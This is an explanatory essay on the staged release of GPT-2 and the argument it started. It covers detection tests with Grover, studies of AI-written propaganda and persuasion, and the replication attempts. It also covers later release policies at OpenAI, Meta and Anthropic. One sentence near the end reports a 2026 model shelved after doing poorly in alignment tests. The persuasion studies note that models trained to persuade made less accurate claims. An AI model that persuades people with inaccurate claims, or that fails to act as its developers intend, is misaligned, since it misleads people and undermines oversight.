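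The group tested whether Grover, a fake-news generator that also works as a detector, could identify the text without having trained on it. Grover missed most of the fine-tuned models' output and was much less accurate on it than on ordinary GPT-2 text, but it correctly labelled almost all of the human-written texts. The researchers argued that Grover could still be useful, because if it flags even one or two percent of an account's posts, an investigator has reason to suspect the account of using a language model.

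That argument depends on a very low false positive rate. Suppose an account has posted 1,000 texts and Grover flags 20 of them. If Grover wrongly flags 0.1% of human texts, a human author would get about one flag, so 20 would be strong evidence. At a rate of 1%, a human author would get about ten, so 20 would be weaker evidence. The Middlebury sample was too small to show which rate is closer to the truth.

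Results also varied with the kind of text. Solaiman and colleagues cite Adelani and colleagues, who fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake reviews and found that Grover could detect the fake Amazon reviews with 97% accuracy.

In a sequel, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse found that GPT-3 could imitate extremist writing without fine-tuning. This removed a step that had required some technical skill. Like the first study, this one examined what the model could write, not its effect on readers.

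### Measured persuasion

Later experiments measured that effect for state propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 to write new articles making the same claims as articles that investigators had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. They tested both sets on 8,221 Americans. Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person edited the prompt or removed weak articles, GPT-3's text was about as persuasive as the original.

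These effects are far larger than any in the immigration experiment, and the better model is probably only part of the reason. Goldstein and colleagues asked about specific claims, on which many participants would not have had a settled view. Kreps and colleagues asked about immigration policy and a border wall, which are among the most familiar issues in American politics.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real propaganda website, DCWeekly, which had links to Russia and posed as an American news outlet. After it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in 2023, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. These findings match OpenAI's fear in 2019 that language models would make propaganda cheaper to produce. The study does not show how many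 people the website persuaded, because the survey participants read the articles at the researchers' request.

In the largest recent experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

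*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) tested chatbots on voters before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. These chatbots could answer each person's objections over several turns, whereas GPT-2 often failed to stay coherent through a single news story.

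## The argument over withholding the model, and what became of staged release

OpenAI's February announcement that it would withhold the model started a dispute among AI researchers. Supporters wanted time to prepare for convincing machine-written text. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and that secrecy would hurt other researchers more than propagandists.

### Time to prepare

One argument for a delay came from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw normally warns the people affected before publishing the details. An attack that comes without such a warning is called a zero-day. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was reluctant to let zero-days become acceptable in AI. He estimated that training a copy would take about 80 graphics processors running for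 a month, at a rental cost of $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He expected another group to need at least a couple of months to reproduce the model.

The same estimate gave Howard an argument for release. A foreign government that wants to influence an election can easily spend $100,000, but most people who would build defences cannot. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should publish the model.

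Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued against the decision in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know about Photoshop doubt a suspicious picture, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. He therefore thought the best defence against GPT-2 was for everyone to know what it could do.

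Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that text is a harder case than pictures. People mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so they can distrust pictures and still communicate. If they had to distrust all text from strangers, they would have to give up something they value online, such as anonymity or open forums.

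Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. Fake comments backing the US repeal of net neutrality had been recognizable because they used almost the same format. GPT-2 could write any number of different comments, and a comment is too short for the model's lapses in coherence to show. OpenAI's detector was also weakest on short texts. Zelikman agreed with Howard that governments and large companies could build their own copies, but he thought the delay gave lawmakers a chance to respond.

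Zhang and OpenAI disagreed less than the titles of these essays suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay in releasing particularly dangerous deceptive technologies, provided OpenAI committed to a release date. OpenAI eventually published all four sizes of the model but never committed to a date in advance.

### Practice for more dangerous models

Some people at OpenAI cared as much about setting a precedent as about GPT-2 itself. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, drew on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including several from OpenAI. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said the company withheld the model both to prevent misuse and as "a symbolic thing". Cameron argued that progress was fast and that researchers would not be ready when it mattered unless they started changing their publication habits now.

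Zelikman also wanted researchers to practise on a case where mistakes would do little harm. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an article by another outside researcher, set aside what GPT-2 could do and concluded that unlimited, human-quality text with a chosen message could be harmful.

This argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, so it is hard to refute with evidence about GPT-2. But a rehearsal also has drawbacks, and critics thought OpenAI was imposing them on others by denying researchers access to the model and misinforming the public.

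### Whether OpenAI exaggerated the danger

Many specialists saw GPT-2 as a routine improvement. One tweeted that it had beaten the previous record on the WikiText-103 test by only 0.8 (perplexity fell from 18.3 to 17.48), and added, "So it's dangerous now." Another researcher, quoted by Shevlane, found the decision to withhold it puzzling because the work was "straight down the middle" of mainstream research. If any strong laboratory could soon build a similar model, withholding GPT-2 would achieve little.

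Zelikman answered with the LAMBADA test, on which GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 99 to 8.6. The gain in accuracy on the same test, which OpenAI also listed, was much smaller, from 59.2% to 63.2%. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives the right word a very low probability, so it can improve greatly while accuracy barely changes. Neither measure shows how well a model can deceive people.

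According to Shevlane, AI usually advances in small steps, so a laboratory that wants to withhold a dangerous model must explain why this particular step matters. Other researchers will then take that explanation as a claim to scientific credit, since a powerful new ability tends to bring both credit and risk.

OpenAI's handling of the press added to the suspicion. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reports that OpenAI briefed selected journalists under embargo before the announcement. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. According to The Next Web, the researcher Anima Anandkumar considered fake news about AI a bigger worry than fake news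 written by AI.

OpenAI's representatives replied that they had never said GPT-2 was known to be dangerous, only that they were not sure it was safe. Cameron's account suggests the worry was real. Colleagues had urged OpenAI not to release the model before the US elections of November 2018, and Cameron was alarmed by the fake news it produced about Brexit. But Cameron also recalled a Google blog post from January 2019 that listed long, realistic articles as an exciting application of a similar model. OpenAI wanted to frame the debate before Google did, so publicity was part of the plan, though that does not make the concern insincere.

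The publicity raised public awareness, as Zhang wanted, but it also reached people with bad intentions. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had prompted the discussions of misuse they saw on forums.

### Checking the claims and studying the model

Zhang also objected that outsiders could not verify OpenAI's results. He pointed out that the company had hand-picked its samples and that the unicorns in the most famous one have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. KDnuggets gave OpenAI more credit because the company had stated how many tries each sample took, which few papers did.

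Outsiders could easily make mistakes, as Zhang did in his own essay. He linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and after OpenAI's Alec Radford pointed this out, he added a correction saying that the right samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

The large set of random outputs that OpenAI published in May partly answered this objection, because anyone could now judge the typical quality of the largest model's text. But outsiders still could not give the model their own prompts, fine-tune it or examine its inner workings. According to Shevlane, many researchers thought they were well placed to study GPT-2's risks, but OpenAI put limiting the model's spread ahead of their access when the two conflicted. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Zelikman, supported the decision but was sad about the applications that independent programmers could not build.

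In May 2019, the team behind Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news, kept its largest generators off the internet but offered them to researchers who emailed the lead author, Rowan Zellers. The team also published its training code and all sizes of its detector. This gave academics easier access than OpenAI's negotiated partnerships did, although it relied on one person to judge who was a genuine researcher.

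### Whether release helps defenders

The Grover team also saw its detection results as a reason to release large generators. OpenAI agreed that releasing them has benefits, but replied that it makes misuse possible and that no defence is perfect.

OpenAI's detection experiments weaken the argument for releasing weights, because its best detector needed samples of GPT-2's text but not the model itself. Weights would have helped defenders prepare for fine-tuned versions, which produce different text, but attackers need the weights to make those versions.

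### Two students copy GPT-2, or nearly

Staged release could work only if nobody else published an equivalent model first. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to announce that he would publish one. On June 6, 2019, he published a long essay defending the plan. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that he would release his copy of the 1.5B model on July 1 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

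He had never worked with this type of model before. The project took him about 200 hours over two months and cost him €600 to €800. He didn't need the $50,000 to $100,000 that Howard had estimated, because Google gave him free use of its specialized processors through a programme for researchers.

A week later Leahy changed his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* describes how he first talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, who were friendly but did not convince him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, then persuaded him. Leahy still stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2, but he now thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then, even when those concerns proved mistaken.

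OpenAI also helped him test his copy, which turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. His *Addendum* gives these perplexities, where lower is better.

| Test | GPT-2, 1.5B | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On LAMBADA, GPT-2 had a perplexity of about nine and Leahy's copy had one of 109, where perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Leahy doubted that his copy wrote better than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. His decision therefore protected nobody directly, and he agreed with a critic that it was mostly symbolic.

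Leahy's failure to copy GPT-2 shows that computing power was not enough. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he had to guess at details that the GPT-2 paper left out, and he used a different training algorithm because the original one needed too much memory. OpenAI had made copying harder by keeping its training code private.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, got around this problem by adapting Grover's public code to GPT-2's training task and keeping most of its settings. In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the 774M model, they and their colleagues published the weights of a 1.5B model they had trained on their own version of WebText (*OpenGPT-2*). Google again provided the computing, worth about $50,000. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, so their copy was far closer to the original than Leahy's.

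The two students who copied GPT-2 gave two reasons for publishing their model. They had no experience in language modelling, so they reasoned that if they could copy GPT-2, many others could too, and OpenAI's delay offered little security. They also accepted the Grover team's argument that large models are the best tool for countering machine-written text. The Grover team, like OpenAI, had withheld its large generators, but its published code made it much easier for others to build one.

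OpenAI thought coordination had partly worked. In August it said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet published a model of the largest size. The groups may have held back for commercial reasons rather than out of caution, since OpenAI also said the conversations involved proprietary systems.

Even a group of mostly careful laboratories would struggle to hold back a model, because it takes only one to publish it. If six groups each have a 10% chance of publishing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

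1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait four to seven months to download a model like the largest GPT-2. OpenAI waited almost nine months to publish its own, so in the final months it was withholding a model whose equivalent people could already get elsewhere.

### What the search for misuse could show

OpenAI monitored forums and found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, though these also had harmless uses. Some people discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no code or documentation for doing so. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that less skilled misusers were a less immediate threat than they had expected.

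Monitoring forums could reveal little about states and other well-funded groups, which were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to tracking these groups and that governments and specialist companies were better equipped to do so.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a state was secretly using GPT-2 for propaganda, and that forum monitoring had a 5% chance of discovering it. After monitoring finds nothing, the probability of secret use is

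0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.49

The search has hardly changed anything. If monitoring had an 80% chance of discovering misuse by amateurs, finding nothing would lower the probability of that from 50% to 17%. (All of these figures are invented for illustration.)

Even perfect monitoring could not have shown whether the delay was worthwhile. OpenAI would have found no misuse whether the delay stopped people who would have misused the 1.5B model or nobody wanted to misuse it. Distinguishing between these cases would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

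The smaller models were public and OpenAI found no clear misuse of them, which suggests weak demand. The comparison is imperfect, because spammers who found the small models too incoherent might have used a better one. Solaiman and colleagues thought it was still difficult to generate convincing messages without a lot of human supervision.

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, revisited the decision in 2024. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he said that even people who correctly predict what will happen are unlikely to predict when. The case of the propaganda site DCWeekly fits his point, since the site began using OpenAI's models only in 2023.

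### Influence on other laboratories

Staged release had its clearest influence in 2019. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, and the Grover team had explicitly adopted similar approaches. AI21 Labs released only a 345M version of its text generator and pointed out that this matched the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover.

OpenAI also worked with the Partnership on AI, an organization whose members include companies and research groups, on norms for publishing risky research. They held a dinner discussion in the spring and began a research project in June on staged release and internal reviews before publication. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Salesforce used a process based on this project when it weighed the possible harm of publishing its language model CTRL and decided to release it.

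Staged release also influenced how researchers describe the options for releasing a model. Irene Solaiman's 2023 paper on the gradient of release placed staged release on a scale from fully closed systems, through access over the internet, to downloadable and fully open ones. *Open for Business* (2023) draws on this idea to argue that companies use the word "open" for systems that differ widely in transparency and reusability.

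### From weights to interfaces, and back

OpenAI dropped staged release for its next model, GPT-3. In 2020 it let people use the model through an interface and kept the weights on its own computers. A developer that provides an interface can cut off a user or change the rules later, control it would gradually give up in a staged release. Shevlane considers interface access a more radical break with scientific publishing than the GPT-2 release.

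There is some continuity between the two, since OpenAI had already given some GPT-2 partners an interface instead of the model. But Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a public interface for producing text at scale could help unskilled people misuse it. OpenAI later built such an interface itself, though one where it could supervise the users. A company can also charge for an interface, so safety was not the only reason to prefer it.

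By 2023, OpenAI was withholding much more than weights. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, highlighted a paragraph in the GPT-4 report where OpenAI declined to give the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. In 2019, OpenAI had published GPT-2's size and design even while holding back the model, which gave outsiders who wanted to copy it far more to work with than they had for GPT-4.

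Facebook's parent company, Meta, took the opposite approach and released OPT-175B as an open alternative to GPT-3 (Giansiracusa, 2022). In October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board that he wanted to release a model of roughly GPT-3's ability. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money (email from a court case, reproduced in Willison, 2026). Critics in 2019 had suspected commercial motives for withholding a model, but a company can also have commercial reasons to release one.

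In early 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, though not everyone at the company agreed (Willison, 2025). In August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, publishing both sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on the same day.

Some decisions from 2026 resemble the one in 2019, but the reasons differ. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as one underlying model with two levels of access. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations doing research in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. This restricts access by user, whereas staged release restricted it by model size and time. Clark now works at Anthropic, and its founders Dario and Daniela Amodei co-wrote the February 2019 post with others, so the company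 certainly knew the precedent, but that alone does not show that it was following it.

The case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is less similar to GPT-2's. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release because the model did poorly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. With GPT-2, OpenAI had worried about people misusing the model, not about what the model might do on its own.

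The disagreement over academic access has also continued. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi calls open models a "lifeline" for academic research, including his own, but accepts that security is a valid reason for restrictions. He adds that regulation may be easier with a small, stable group of large developers, because someone is then liable when a model causes harm.
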